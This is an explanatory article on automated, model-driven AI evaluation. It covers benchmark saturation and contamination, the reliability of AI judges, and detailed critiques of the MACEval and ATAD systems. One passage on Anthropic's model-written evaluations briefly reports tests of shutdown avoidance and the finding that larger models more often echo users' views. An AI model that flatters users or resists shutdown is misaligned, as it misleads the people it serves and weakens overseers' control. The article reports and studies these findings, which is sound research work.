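# Automatic, continually updated evaluation of AI models by networks of AI agents and AI judges

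## Why models are used to write and grade tests for other models

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers give to many artificial intelligence (AI) models under the same conditions to compare their scores. Each item also includes its grading rule or reference answer (an answer that graders treat as correct), if it has one. Most benchmarks for large language models, the systems that produce text in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are fixed, meaning that people collect the items once and run every new model on the same set. The model being evaluated is called the target model.

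Fixed benchmarks take a lot of expert labour and often do not last long. A well-known example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source software that a model has to repair. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), expert engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems in 2024, with three experts on each, to select 500. By February 2026 OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on it. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that static benchmarks go out of date quickly and human evaluation does not scale, and it calls for models to take over the work. In some systems that already do this, models write the test items during the evaluation, which is called in-run generation.

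### How a fixed benchmark wears out

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified was vulnerable to it from the start, because its problems and their solutions come from public code that many companies train on. To gauge its extent, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models: GPT-5.2 Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 was given the task, the tests and the original human repair, and had 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce details. A judge model rated how much the other model reproduced, and staff read the strongest examples used in OpenAI's post. All three models could reproduce the original repair, or exact wording from the problem, for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash could give details of the repair, including line numbers, from a task's ID alone. OpenAI also found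 signs that models do better on problems they have seen in training, but did not say how many points this adds to a score.

Tests also stop being useful when they saturate, meaning that the best models score so close to the top that the test no longer separates them. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, is now saturated. The leaderboard in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), dated 1 September, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 95.45%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.20% and Grok 4.6 at 94.70%. First and third place are about one and a half questions apart, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. Three days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) also dropped the test from its index, which combines several tests into one measure of model ability. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), tests that their makers expected to stay hard for years now saturate within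 months.

How common is this? Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, examined 60 text benchmarks and the scores of the five best models on each. They compared the gap between the first score, s₁, and the fifth, s₅, with the noise one would expect from a test of n items:

SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

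saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index approaches 1 when the gap between the leading models is too small to distinguish from noise, and 0 when the gap is clear. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks had an index of 0.7 or more, which Akhtar and colleagues call high, and 14 of those had an index of 0.9 or more.

The finding that "nearly half of benchmarks are saturated" depends partly on the formula for the index. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives a standard error (SE) of 3.4 percentage points and an index of 0.92. The formula divides by the square root of the number of problems, n, so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the results. For MATH-500, √n is about 22. Dividing by 500 instead would give an index of about 0.14, which counts as low. The finding therefore holds for one reasonable setting of the index,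 and I would not rely on the exact share. The finding that larger tests saturate less is also partly built into the formula, since a larger n lowers the index for any given scores.

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between private tests, whose questions stay hidden, and public ones. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), the research group behind the paper, went further in its slides and listed private test sets among the things that do not prevent saturation. That claim is too strong for the data, because the sample had 56 public benchmarks and only four private ones. The researchers found no sign that secrecy helps, but a sample of four private tests was unlikely to reveal a moderate benefit.

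Secrecy may still help against contamination. According to an abstract for a session at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, a model cannot train on a test it has never seen. New questions work in a similar way, but neither remedy makes a question harder. LiveBench is regularly updated to limit contamination, yet its index was 0.99, with the leaders bunched at around 79%. Akhtar and colleagues would call this stagnation, since the leaders are still some way from a perfect score. A model that writes new items during the run can prevent the tested models from relying on memorised answers. To prevent saturation, it must also be able to write harder items and check that they are harder and still correct. It is not yet known whether items written by models hold up as well as items from experts. In the same sample, expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age,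 while the fully synthetic ones had low saturation but were too recent to tell much.

### Who writes, who checks, who grades

An automated evaluation has to write an item, check it, grade the answer and choose the next item. In a simple addition test, a generator, the agent that writes items, produces "23445 + 22784". A checker tests whether the item is valid before it counts. Here the checker can be a few lines of code, which also compute the reference answer, 46229. When the target model replies, code compares the reply with 46229 and records a pass or a fail. A routing rule then picks the next item, perhaps with six-digit numbers after a pass and four-digit numbers after a fail.

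Nothing in this run depends on a model's opinion. The generator could even be a random-number function. MACEval, an interview run by a network of models, is the first full agent network in the following sections. The questions are again which jobs a model does, which jobs code does, and where a person steps in.

Code can reliably grade arithmetic, but on larger tasks its grades are only as good as the tests people wrote. OpenAI's engineers audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or problem descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one problem, the tests imported a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so a working fix that used any other name failed. Tests can also pass work that should fail. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of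 the software reviewed AI-written fixes that the automatic grader had passed, and they would have rejected many of them.

Models have already proved useful for checking tests under human supervision. After giving up SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as its successor, then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of the tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. In one, agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision; this review marked 200 of the 731 tasks as broken. In the other, five engineers looked at each flagged task, and they marked 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The agents found the same broad kinds of fault as the engineers but were more lenient, and a lenient checker lets broken tasks through.

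Some questions cannot be graded by code. If a model is asked to explain to a worried parent why the doctor refused antibiotics for a child's cold, a program can count the words and look for "virus", but it cannot tell whether the explanation is correct, clear and tactful. Benchmark makers are moving towards such tasks partly because the easily graded ones are running out. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the older benchmarks as sets of text-only tasks that are easy to grade, that human experts can do within hours, and that those experts do better than AI. On this view, new benchmarks have to give up at least one of these properties. For work that is hard to grade, Epoch AI proposed using existing human judging, as when the official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions. This method is sound but slow. A cheaper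 alternative is a judge, which in this report means a model that grades an answer or a transcript of a longer task.

In single-answer grading, a judge marks one answer at a time, say from 1 to 10, or as a pass or fail against a list of criteria. Twenty target models then need twenty gradings per question, but competent answers tend to get the same mark. In pairwise grading, the judge compares two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. This can reveal smaller differences, but twenty models make 190 pairs per question, and the winner of a pair may still be a bad answer. The order of the two answers in the prompt can also affect the verdict, which is one of several judge biases that later audits measure.

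A judge can work in either mode with or without a reference answer. When it has a reference, it mostly has to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. Otherwise, it has to know the subject well enough to tell right from wrong, which is difficult when the target model may be stronger than the judge.

### Measuring whether a judge is any good

Researchers usually test an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with those of people or of a program that has the correct answers. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which both graders give the same verdict. In *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (2026), one model extracted experimental records from chemistry papers and a second model judged them without an answer key. The researchers then compared the judge's verdicts with those of a program that had the key. The two graders agreed on 242 (93.4%) of the 259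 records that had a direct counterpart in the key. They agreed on only three of the other 37 records, so agreement over all 296 was 82.8%.

Raw agreement has a deeper fault. Suppose 100 answers, of which 90 are right, and a judge that passes everything. It agrees with the truth 90% of the time and has not detected a single error. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two graders would reach by chance, given how often each of them passes an answer:

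κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. The judge passes 100% of the answers and the truth passes 90%, so pₑ = 1.0 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9. Kappa is therefore zero. A second judge, which makes some mistakes in both directions, has the same raw agreement and a very different kappa:

| | Passes everything | Catches most errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers passed | 90 of 90 | 82 of 90 |
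| Wrong answers failed | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90% | 77.2% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.56 |

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and a negative kappa means less agreement than chance would produce. The raw percentage of agreement isn't enough to calculate kappa. The 93.4% from the chemistry records could go with a high or low kappa, depending on how many records each grader passed.

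Often the interest lies in the ranking of models more than in single verdicts. Spearman correlation compares two rankings. If no ranks are tied, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. With five models, a test that swaps the best two and gets the rest right still scores 0.9, although the order of the best two may be the one thing a reader wanted to know. Spearman correlation also ignores the scores behind the ranks. When Akhtar and colleagues replaced √n in their saturation index by n, the two versions ranked the 60 benchmarks with a correlation of 0.92. Only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, from "very low" to "very high".

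All three statistics measure agreement with a standard that may be wrong. They can therefore show reliability, which is how closely repeated measurements agree, without showing validity, which is how well a measurement reflects what it is meant to measure. For example, two graders who share a misconception will agree closely even though both are wrong.

### From model-written questions to model judges

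Using models to write tests and using models to grade them have separate origins. In December 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They used language models to write 154 sets of test questions, on topics such as political opinions and avoiding shutdown, and to filter the results. Crowdworkers who checked samples agreed with 90 to 100% of the labels. Most questions were yes-or-no or multiple choice, so grading needed no judge, and the questions were finished before testing began. In early results, larger models more often repeated a user's views back to them.

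MT-Bench, which Lianmin Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to judge answers to 80 two-part questions on writing, mathematics, coding and other subjects. GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of pairwise verdicts, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. People widely quoted these figures as proof that a model could stand in for a human grader, but the figures exclude ties. With ties counted, they were 66% and 63%. Chance alone would give 50% agreement without ties and a third with them. Correcting for chance at those rates gives GPT-4 a kappa of about 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them. GPT-4 was no worse than another expert on these questions, but the experts did not agree especially well themselves. In the same paper, GPT-4 misjudged 70% of cases in a small set of mathematics answers when it had no reference answer, and 15% when it first solved the problem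 itself and used its own solution as the reference.

Model judges have become much more common since then. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) mapped 14,767 papers from January 2022 to August 2026 that introduced or updated a test for language models. Among papers from the first eight months of each year, the share that used a model for grading rose from 25.8% in 2024 to 35.5% in 2025 and 40.3% in 2026. Direct grading by people fell from 9.8% to 4.7% between 2024 and 2026. The share of papers with model-generated test material rose from 15.6% in 2022 to 49.5% in 2024 and has since stayed at around half (49.5%, 53.1% and 51.3% in the same three eight-month periods).

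These labels also came from a model, GLM-5.3-Flash, which read the full text of each paper. Wang confirmed that 99 of 100 sampled papers belonged in the collection. He did not measure how accurate the labels were, but he calculated how much errors could change the results. If 5% of the labels in each year were wrong in the least favourable way, the rise in model grading from 2024 to 2026 would shrink from 14.5 percentage points to 4.5. The same error rate could turn the 1.8-point change in model-generated material into a fall of 8 points or a rise of 12. So the growth in model grading is fairly secure, but the plateau in model-generated material is less certain.

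Few of these papers describe evaluations without people. Of the 3,272 that used models both to generate material and to grade, 77.3% also used material written by people or recorded from the real world, and 61.7% also graded by some other means. Tests that generate scored items during the run appeared in 6.7% of papers in 2024 and 7.5% in 2026, while about 95% of papers in both years had a fixed collection of items or tasks.

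## MACEval: an interview run by a network of models

MACEval, short for multi-agent continual evaluation, is one of the few tests that generate their scored questions during the run. One language model interviews another, making the questions harder as long as the candidate copes and stopping when the candidate gets nothing right. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MACEval*, describe the system as "human-free and automatic". They applied it to 23 models, 15 on text tasks and eight on image tasks. The strongest, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, came out in early 2025. The scores are now out of date and are useful mainly for seeing how well the method works.

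### Roles and the interview loop

The interviewee is the target model. The interviewer is the generator, which writes the questions and decides after each round whether to move on to harder ones. In the main text experiment, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, interviewed all 15 language models, including itself. The supervisor is a checker, in this case Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It reads the dialogue, looks for questions that repeat earlier ones, make no sense or contain invented material, and gives a score from 1 to 10.

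Ordinary programs, which Chen and colleagues call external functions, do much of the remaining work but do not count as a role. They scramble texts, delete parts of computer programs and compute correct answers.

An interview starts at difficulty level 1. The interviewer writes ten items at that level, the target answers them, and the system computes the accuracy at level t:

ACC(t) = (correct answers at level t) / 10

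If the accuracy is above zero, the interviewer moves on to level t + 1. Otherwise, the interview ends. Suppose a model answers 50 questions, ten at each of levels 1 to 5, and gets 10, 10, 10, 1 and 0 right. Its accuracies add up to 3.1, and level 4 is the highest at which it got anything right, so its result is 3.1/4. The sum of the accuracies is called ACC-AUC.

The main attraction of MACEval's design is that a test with no last question should never saturate. This works for tasks such as multiplication, where the numbers can always get longer, but not for every task in MACEval. In one task, the difficulty is the share of words with scrambled letters, which cannot go above 100%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.871/10 on that task and was still getting nearly everything right at level 10, which was apparently the highest level.

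### A tree question from prompt to grade

In MACEval's tree task, a model must find the post-order list of a binary tree's nodes from the pre-order and in-order lists. A binary tree is a branching diagram in which each point, or node, has at most one left branch and one right branch below it. The three lists are standard ways to order the nodes. Pre-order puts each node before everything below it. In-order gives the left branch, then the node, then the right branch. Post-order puts each node after everything below it. For a tree with 2 at the top, 1 on the left and 3 on the right, the three lists are 2 1 3, 1 2 3 and 1 3 2. If every node has a different number, the pre-order and in-order lists together determine the tree, so there is exactly one correct post-order list.

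At each difficulty level, the interviewer's prompt requires a tree with exactly level + 2 layers and between 2^(level+1) and 2^(level+2) − 1 nodes. A level 1 tree therefore has three layers and four to seven nodes, and each further level adds a layer and roughly doubles the number of nodes. The prompt also includes earlier items, which the new one must not repeat. The interviewer returns all three lists, so it writes the reference answer along with the question.

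In Chen and colleagues' printed example, the interviewer produced a tree of 17 nodes with 50 at the top. A program then checked the item and made no change to the interviewer's post-order list, which begins 12 13 15 10 20 and ends with 50, because the list was correct. The target model gets only the pre-order and in-order lists and has to return the post-order list. Its answer counts as right if it matches the reference.

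The answer in this example is correct, but the tree has the wrong shape. A tree of 17 nodes belongs to level 3, which requires five layers, but the tree built from the two lists has seven. A seven-layer tree belongs to level 5 and should have at least 64 nodes, so the printed item does not meet the requirements of any level. One example is not enough to tell how often this happened in the experiments, but it does show that an item's difficulty needs to be checked separately from its answer. This matters because the whole score depends on the difficulty levels.

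The program had more to correct in other examples. When asked for a multiplication problem, the interviewer wrote 123.456 × 789.123 and gave the answer as 97,406.100088. The program replaced this with the correct answer, 97,421.969088. Without the correction, a target model that multiplied correctly would have failed the item. In another task, the interviewer had to put four hyphens into a string of characters but put in only three, so the program added the fourth.

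### The tasks and what makes them harder

MACEval has nine tasks. Seven of them use text, and since some of these can become harder in two ways, they give ten settings:

| Setting | What the target does | What increases with the level | Where the reference answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled text | Restores a text of about 100 words | Share of words with letters out of order | Interviewer's original text |
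| Masked text | Fills in characters replaced by asterisks | Share of characters masked | Interviewer's original text |
| String parsing | Counts a certain character in a string | Length of the string | Prompt, with a correction by code |
| Arithmetic, scale | Multiplies two decimal numbers | Number of digits | Code |
| Arithmetic, operations | Works out a longer expression | Number of operations | Code |
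| Tree traversal | Gives the post-order list | Number of nodes and layers | Code |
| Shortest path, nodes | Finds the shortest route through a network | Number of nodes | Code |
| Shortest path, edges | Finds the shortest route through a network | Connections per node | Code |
| Code generation | Writes a program to a specification | Number of independent paths through the program | Interviewer |
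| Debugging | Repairs a program with parts missing | Share of the program removed | Interviewer's program and expected output |

The two image tasks follow the same principle. In the first, the interviewer writes descriptions, image generators turn them into pictures, and a program adds more and more noise. In the second, a program fills a grid with small icons, and the target counts how many times one of them appears. The grid starts at three by three and grows.

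Code generation depends most on the interviewer's judgement. The interviewer examines each program the target writes. If the program passes, the interviewer adds a requirement, such as another loop or an "if" condition, and the target tries again. The interviewer therefore both generates the tasks and judges the answers, whereas in arithmetic a program can correct the interviewer.

### Networks of interviews

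Chen and colleagues describe four layouts for the network of models, which are connected by interviews. In a line, the target has one interview after another. In a star, several interviewers question the same target. They can all test the same skill and average their results, or each can test a different one. A tree starts with basic abilities and branches into harder ones, for instance from arithmetic to calculus and then to proofs. A hybrid network also lets target models talk to each other, which would suit tests of debate or teamwork.

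The user chooses the layout and the order of the tasks beforehand. Within each task, the interview either goes up a level or stops. An overall score adds up the results along the chosen route. The experiments used mostly single interviews, lines of two tasks and small stars, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks have yet to be built. There is much less evidence for the hybrid layout than for the line.

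The layouts matter mainly because of message passing. When one interview ends, its record goes to the next interviewer, which uses it to write new items:

(q, a)ₜ₊₁ = M((q, a)ₜ, D)

Here (q, a)ₜ is the current question with its answer, D is the collected dialogue, and M is the next interviewer. For example, after an interview on multiplication, the interviewer for longer expressions receives the questions already asked and examples of properly formatted items. At the end of the route, the supervisor receives the record of the whole network.

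### How many of the questions were faulty

Interviewers often produce faulty items. With GPT-4o as interviewer and no message passing, 52% of the tree items broke the required format or repeated earlier items. The rate was 50% for arithmetic with several operations, 42% for masked text, 36% for scrambled text and only 2% for multiplication.

These figures exclude wrong reference answers, which Chen and colleagues examined separately. When they used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, as the interviewer for the tree task, its own post-order list disagreed with the program's in 56% of cases, so it could not have supplied reliable reference answers. The rate was much lower for GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues conclude that the interviewer should be a fairly strong model and that external code is also needed.

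Message passing reduced the format and repetition faults in the second task of each two-task line:

| Second task | Faulty items without message passing | Faulty items with message passing | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked text | 42% | 18% | −24 |
| Arithmetic, operations | 50% | 4% | −46 |
| Shortest path, edges | 36% | 22% | −14 |
| Debugging | 18% | 14% | −4 |

Chen and colleagues report an average reduction of 22%, which is in percentage points because it is the mean of the last column. The average fault rate fell from 36.5% to 14.5%, a relative drop of about 60%. More than half of the total improvement comes from one task. All the printed rates are multiples of 2%, which would fit a sample of 50 items per task. If that is the sample size, the improvement in debugging is two items. The tree task, which had the highest fault rate, was not in any of the four lines.

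Chen and colleagues call message passing a special kind of prompt engineering, and that seems right, because the second interviewer gets examples in the correct format and a list of questions to avoid. A single interviewer with the same material in its prompt might do just as well. If so, the benefit would come from the examples and not from the network.

An interviewer that can help the next one might also mislead it. To test this, Chen and colleagues inserted meaningless strings of characters into the messages for the tree task, and the fault rate did not change. They add that the supervisor can notice nonsense more easily as it builds up, and can then order a new item. But random characters are easy to ignore, so a well-formed question with a wrong answer, or an easy question labelled as hard, would be a tougher test.

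A short program could also write the arithmetic, tree and network problems, at exactly the right size and without repeats. The model is more useful for the text and programming tasks, which need a new story or problem description, but code can check less in these tasks.

### Changing the interviewer

If MACEval measures the target, the result should not depend much on who asks the questions. Chen and colleagues had three other models repeat some of the interviews. The table shows their results together with those of GPT-4o from the main experiment, with one column for each interviewer:

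| Target | Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Masked text | 5.289/6 | 5.218/6 | 5.087/6 | 5.083/6 |
| | Multiplication | 1.3/2 | 0.8/1 | 1.4/2 | 1.3/2 |
| | Trees | 2.8/3 | 2.8/3 | 3.3/4 | 2.6/3 |
| | Debugging | 14.6/18 | 14.9/17 | 14.1/15 | 12.9/13 |
| Qwen3-8B | Masked text | 2.846/4 | 3.095/4 | 2.818/4 | 2.905/4 |
| | Multiplication | 1.0/1 | 1.0/2 | 0.9/2 | 1.0/2 |
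| | Trees | 1.1/2 | 1.4/2 | 1.4/2 | 2.0/3 |
| | Debugging | 11.5/14 | 11.2/14 | 11.7/14 | 10.9/12 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Masked text | 3.006/4 | 2.946/4 | 2.930/4 | 2.998/4 |
| | Multiplication | 0.2/1 | 0.1/1 | 0.3/1 | 0.2/1 |
| | Trees | 0/0 | 0/0 | 0/0 | 0/0 |
| | Debugging | 9.3/12 | 9.6/12 | 9.4/12 | 9.0/11 |

Chen and colleagues find that results are consistent across interviewers in most cases, except on tasks that require the interviewer to write more complex text. In debugging, the clearest example, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached level 18 with GPT-4o as interviewer, 17 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 15 with DeepSeek-V3 and 13 with Qwen2.5-7B. The other two targets also had their lowest ceilings with Qwen2.5-7B, by one or two levels. This is likely because the interviewer has to supply a clear problem, a working program and the expected output. If any of these is faulty, a good repair can fail.

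A weak interviewer does not always lower the score. Qwen3-8B scored 1.1 on trees with GPT-4o as the interviewer and 2.0 with Qwen2.5-7B. A faulty answer key probably doesn't explain the difference, since the program had checked the answers, and the difference is rather large for chance. Perhaps Qwen2.5-7B wrote easier trees at the same nominal level.

The ranking of similar models can also change with the interviewer. In multiplication, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Qwen3-8B with three of the four interviewers but lost 0.8 to 1.0 when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the interviewer. In masked text, Llama3.1-8B was slightly ahead of Qwen3-8B with the same three interviewers but behind with Gemini 2.5 Pro. So "consistent" fits only the large gaps in the table.

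Using several interviewers is a sensible remedy. When Qwen2.5-7B interviewed itself, its scrambled-text score rose from 6.797 to 6.833, and with three interviewers in a star it was 6.802. These differences are too small to support a conclusion either way. In another comparison, GPT-4o replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet as supervisor, and all three of the target's scores stayed the same to the last digit.

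### Stability and agreement with other rankings

Ten questions per level is a small number, so Chen and colleagues also tried 20, 30 and 50, with Qwen2.5-72B as the target. Its tree score stayed between 2.40 and 2.50, and its masked-text score between 4.244 and 4.256. They then repeated the interview ten times with ten questions per level and ten times with 20 and found no significant difference between the average scores.

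The tree results are more stable than expected. The 95% interval for ten questions runs from 2.41 to 2.46. If every answer were an independent success or failure, the interval for the average of ten interviews should be about four times as wide. This may be because GPT-4o wrote much the same trees each time. The score would then be very repeatable, but repeating the interview would reveal less about how the model does on other trees.

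In another experiment, which bears on contamination, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o change the numbers in ten mathematics competition problems of increasing difficulty, and compared the results with those on a fixed set. With changed numbers, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 51% on the easiest problem to 8% on the hardest; on the fixed set, it fell from 46% to 3%. They take the slightly higher scores with changed numbers as a more genuine measure of performance, but a model that had memorised the original problems should have done better on the fixed set. Both versions get harder in a similar way, but the results give no sign that changing the numbers removed an effect of contamination.

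The main evidence for MACEval's validity is that its results had an average correlation of 0.9509 with two established rankings. One is LiveBench, a benchmark with answers that code can grade. The other is Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

That figure is high, but results on different language-model benchmarks tend to be correlated anyway. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories. Part of the difference between 0.73 and 0.95 may come from the choice of statistic. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) compared many pairs of benchmarks and found that score correlations were about 0.2 higher than Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree.

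The choice of models matters more. MACEval's pool runs from Llama3.2-3B, with three billion parameters, to Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models of its time. Almost any sensible test will put these two in the right order, and a few such easy distinctions can produce a high correlation. A standard formula gives an idea of the effect. Let r be the correlation in the full pool and u the spread of scores in a group of similar models, as a fraction of the spread in the full pool. If the noise is the same throughout, the correlation within the smaller group is

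r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.95 and u = 1/4, r′ is about 0.61. A test that agrees almost perfectly with LiveBench over the whole range could therefore predict the order of the leading models only moderately well.

Perlitz and colleagues found the same in real benchmarks. The benchmarks agreed less on models with neighbouring ranks than on models chosen at random, and they almost never agreed on the top three. Perlitz and colleagues recommend comparing at least ten models from the whole range of ability, with separate figures for groups of close competitors. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites their advice on numbers for its comparison of 15 models. MACEval's pool of 15 language models also meets the minimum, but a single average over the whole pool cannot show how well MACEval ranks the best models.

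The tree scores suggest that MACEval would struggle to tell the best models apart. The top five scored 3.2, 3.1, 3.1, 3.1 and 3.0, a difference of two correct answers between first and fifth. This is partly because each level has roughly twice as many nodes as the one before, so two models may fail at the same level even if one can handle trees 50% larger than the other can.

LiveBench is also not a fully independent standard for MACEval. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) includes a task in which a program inserts typing errors into recent scientific abstracts and the model must correct them without changing anything else. MACEval's scrambled-text task uses almost word for word the same instructions, although GPT-4o writes the texts. The shared task is one of LiveBench's 18, so it can explain only a small part of the correlation.

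### What people still do

MACEval's claim to be free of humans is true in the sense that no person has to write a question or grade an answer while it is running, which saves real effort. But people chose the nine tasks, wrote the prompts and programs, and decided what each difficulty level means, such as that one more level should double the size of a tree. Chen and colleagues also downloaded over 100 icons for the counting task and collected ten news articles by hand for a later experiment.

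Chen and colleagues also used human judges to test the supervisor. They had two experts and eight other people from the campus assess dialogues from four tasks with high fault rates, and compared their verdicts with those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models agreed with the experts on whether a dialogue contained a hallucination (invented content) in 90 to 95% of cases, and with the other eight people in 90 to 93%. When people and models gave scores from 1 to 5, the rank correlation between their scores was 0.81 to 0.89.

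Chen and colleagues probably printed the scale backwards. As printed, 1 stands for an accurate and trustworthy response and 5 for one that is almost entirely invented, yet they write that over 95% of the queries got a 4 or higher and treat this as proof of good quality. A higher score also means better quality in the supervisor's own prompt. The correlation would not change as long as people and models used the same direction.

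If over 95% of the material was good, a supervisor that never reported a hallucination would do about as well on the yes-or-no question. Cohen's kappa corrects for this weakness of raw agreement. The rank correlations are better evidence, because a supervisor cannot get them by giving everything the same score. But they do not cover every fault. The scale is about accuracy and invention, so a question that repeats an earlier one could get full marks. Repetition was one of the two faults behind the 52% rate for trees.

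In the published example of the supervisor's work, it makes another kind of mistake by approving an item with two plausible answers. The interviewer had written a story in which a shadowy figure "loo*ed in the do*rway", with asterisks for the missing letters. The original word was "loomed", but "looked" also fits, so a target model could give a sensible answer that doesn't match the original text. The supervisor called the instructions clear, found no flaws and gave the item 10 out of 10.

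Chen and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit. MACEval needs tasks whose difficulty can be expressed as a number, which rules out many others. Adding a digit makes a multiplication problem harder, but no similar rule makes a legal question or a piece of advice one level harder. The need for reliable answers narrows the choice further, since a program that can check every tree or route problem can also solve it. MACEval is therefore best suited to testing whether a language model can do things that ordinary software already does.

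Their attempt to include less structured work shows the difficulty. In one experiment, the interviewer asked the target to paraphrase, simplify or summarise the ten news articles from July 2025, and kept increasing the number of requests per round. The models' success rate fell so slowly that waiting for zero would have taken too long, so Chen and colleagues stopped at 50%. GPT-4o reached 88 requests and Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 113. The grade depended only on whether the target had followed the instructions, so a summary that misrepresented the article could still pass.

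## ATAD: a teacher model writes, an orchestrator checks, a student answers

ATAD (Agent-Centric Text Anomaly Detection) covers tasks that MACEval has to leave out because their difficulty can't be set with a number. In ATAD, models decide what would make an item harder and whether the harder version is still sound. Two earlier systems also used models to write and check items but did not adjust the difficulty based on the tested model's answers.

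In *Benchmark Self-Evolving* (2024), Wang, Long and colleagues used GPT-4 agents to rewrite items from four existing benchmarks. In one original problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she uses seven and sells the rest at $2 each, and the task is to work out her daily earnings. The agents can ask a different question about the same facts, ask a harder one (how many days until she has saved $100?), paraphrase the facts, add irrelevant ones such as milk from her cows, change the numbers, or ask about one part of the solution. Wang and colleagues kept a new item only if a verifier accepted its answer and rejected a deliberately wrong one, which removed about 24% of the new items. They read 115 of the remaining items themselves, all of which ChatGPT had got wrong, and judged 110 of the items to be correct. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 92% on the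 originals to 73% on the rewritten versions. *Towards Self-Evolving Benchmarks* (2025) says the method mainly tests robustness and does not aim to make the tasks themselves more complex.

*BENCHAGENTS* (Butt, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o agents to build benchmarks from a description of the task. A planning agent proposes the parameters and quality checks, a generation agent produces the items, a verification agent tests them, and an evaluation agent writes the grading rules. In a benchmark on scheduling meetings, code checks that at least one time slot suits everyone, while a model checks that the request is clear. In a benchmark on long texts with many constraints, a model also checks whether the constraints are compatible, and 27% of the items failed. Two people annotated 50 items from each benchmark, and the model's checks matched their verdicts in 76 to 96% of cases.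 Developers could also edit every agent's output. For the scheduling benchmark, their edits amounted to as much as 41% of a plan and 34% of a program.

### Finding the sentence that does not belong

A text anomaly is a fault in an otherwise normal passage, such as a sentence that goes off topic or contradicts another. In *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol*, Yoa, Yoon and colleagues (2026) chose text anomalies for ATAD because finding one requires comparing several sentences, yet the answer is just a number or a true/false verdict. They also saw anomalies as a hard test of their method, since making one subtler can easily make it ambiguous. They took the format from US admissions exams such as the GRE and LSAT.

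ATAD has seven tasks. The last column gives the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the highest average in the main experiment:

| Task | What the target has to do | Random guessing | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence context | Find the off-topic sentence | 17–20% | 65.8% |
| Paragraph order | Say whether the order of sentences is coherent | 50% | 31.8% |
| Blank | Find the least suitable of five words or phrases | 20% | 65.0% |
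| Bridge | Find the sentence that fails to link two paragraphs | 20% | 59.5% |
| Reference | Find the sentence with an unclear "it" or "they" | 20% | 53.5% |
| Contradiction | Find the illogical sentence | 20% | 57.5% |
| Tone | Find the sentence in the wrong style | 20% | 86.8% |

Grading these answers needs no judge, but the reference answer depends on the models that write and check the item. No simple program can work out which sentence is off topic in the way that one can correct MACEval's multiplication problems.

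### How the loop runs

The teacher is the generator. Its prompt contains a task, a topic such as psychology, and an instruction to include an anomaly that takes careful reading to find. Each extra difficulty, such as a reversal of cause and effect, has a 50% chance of being added to the prompt. The teacher returns the passage and the reference answer.

The orchestrator receives each item with its reference answer and checks that the item is complete, fits the task, contains an identifiable anomaly and has one clear solution. If the item fails, the orchestrator explains what is wrong and the teacher tries again, up to a set number of attempts.

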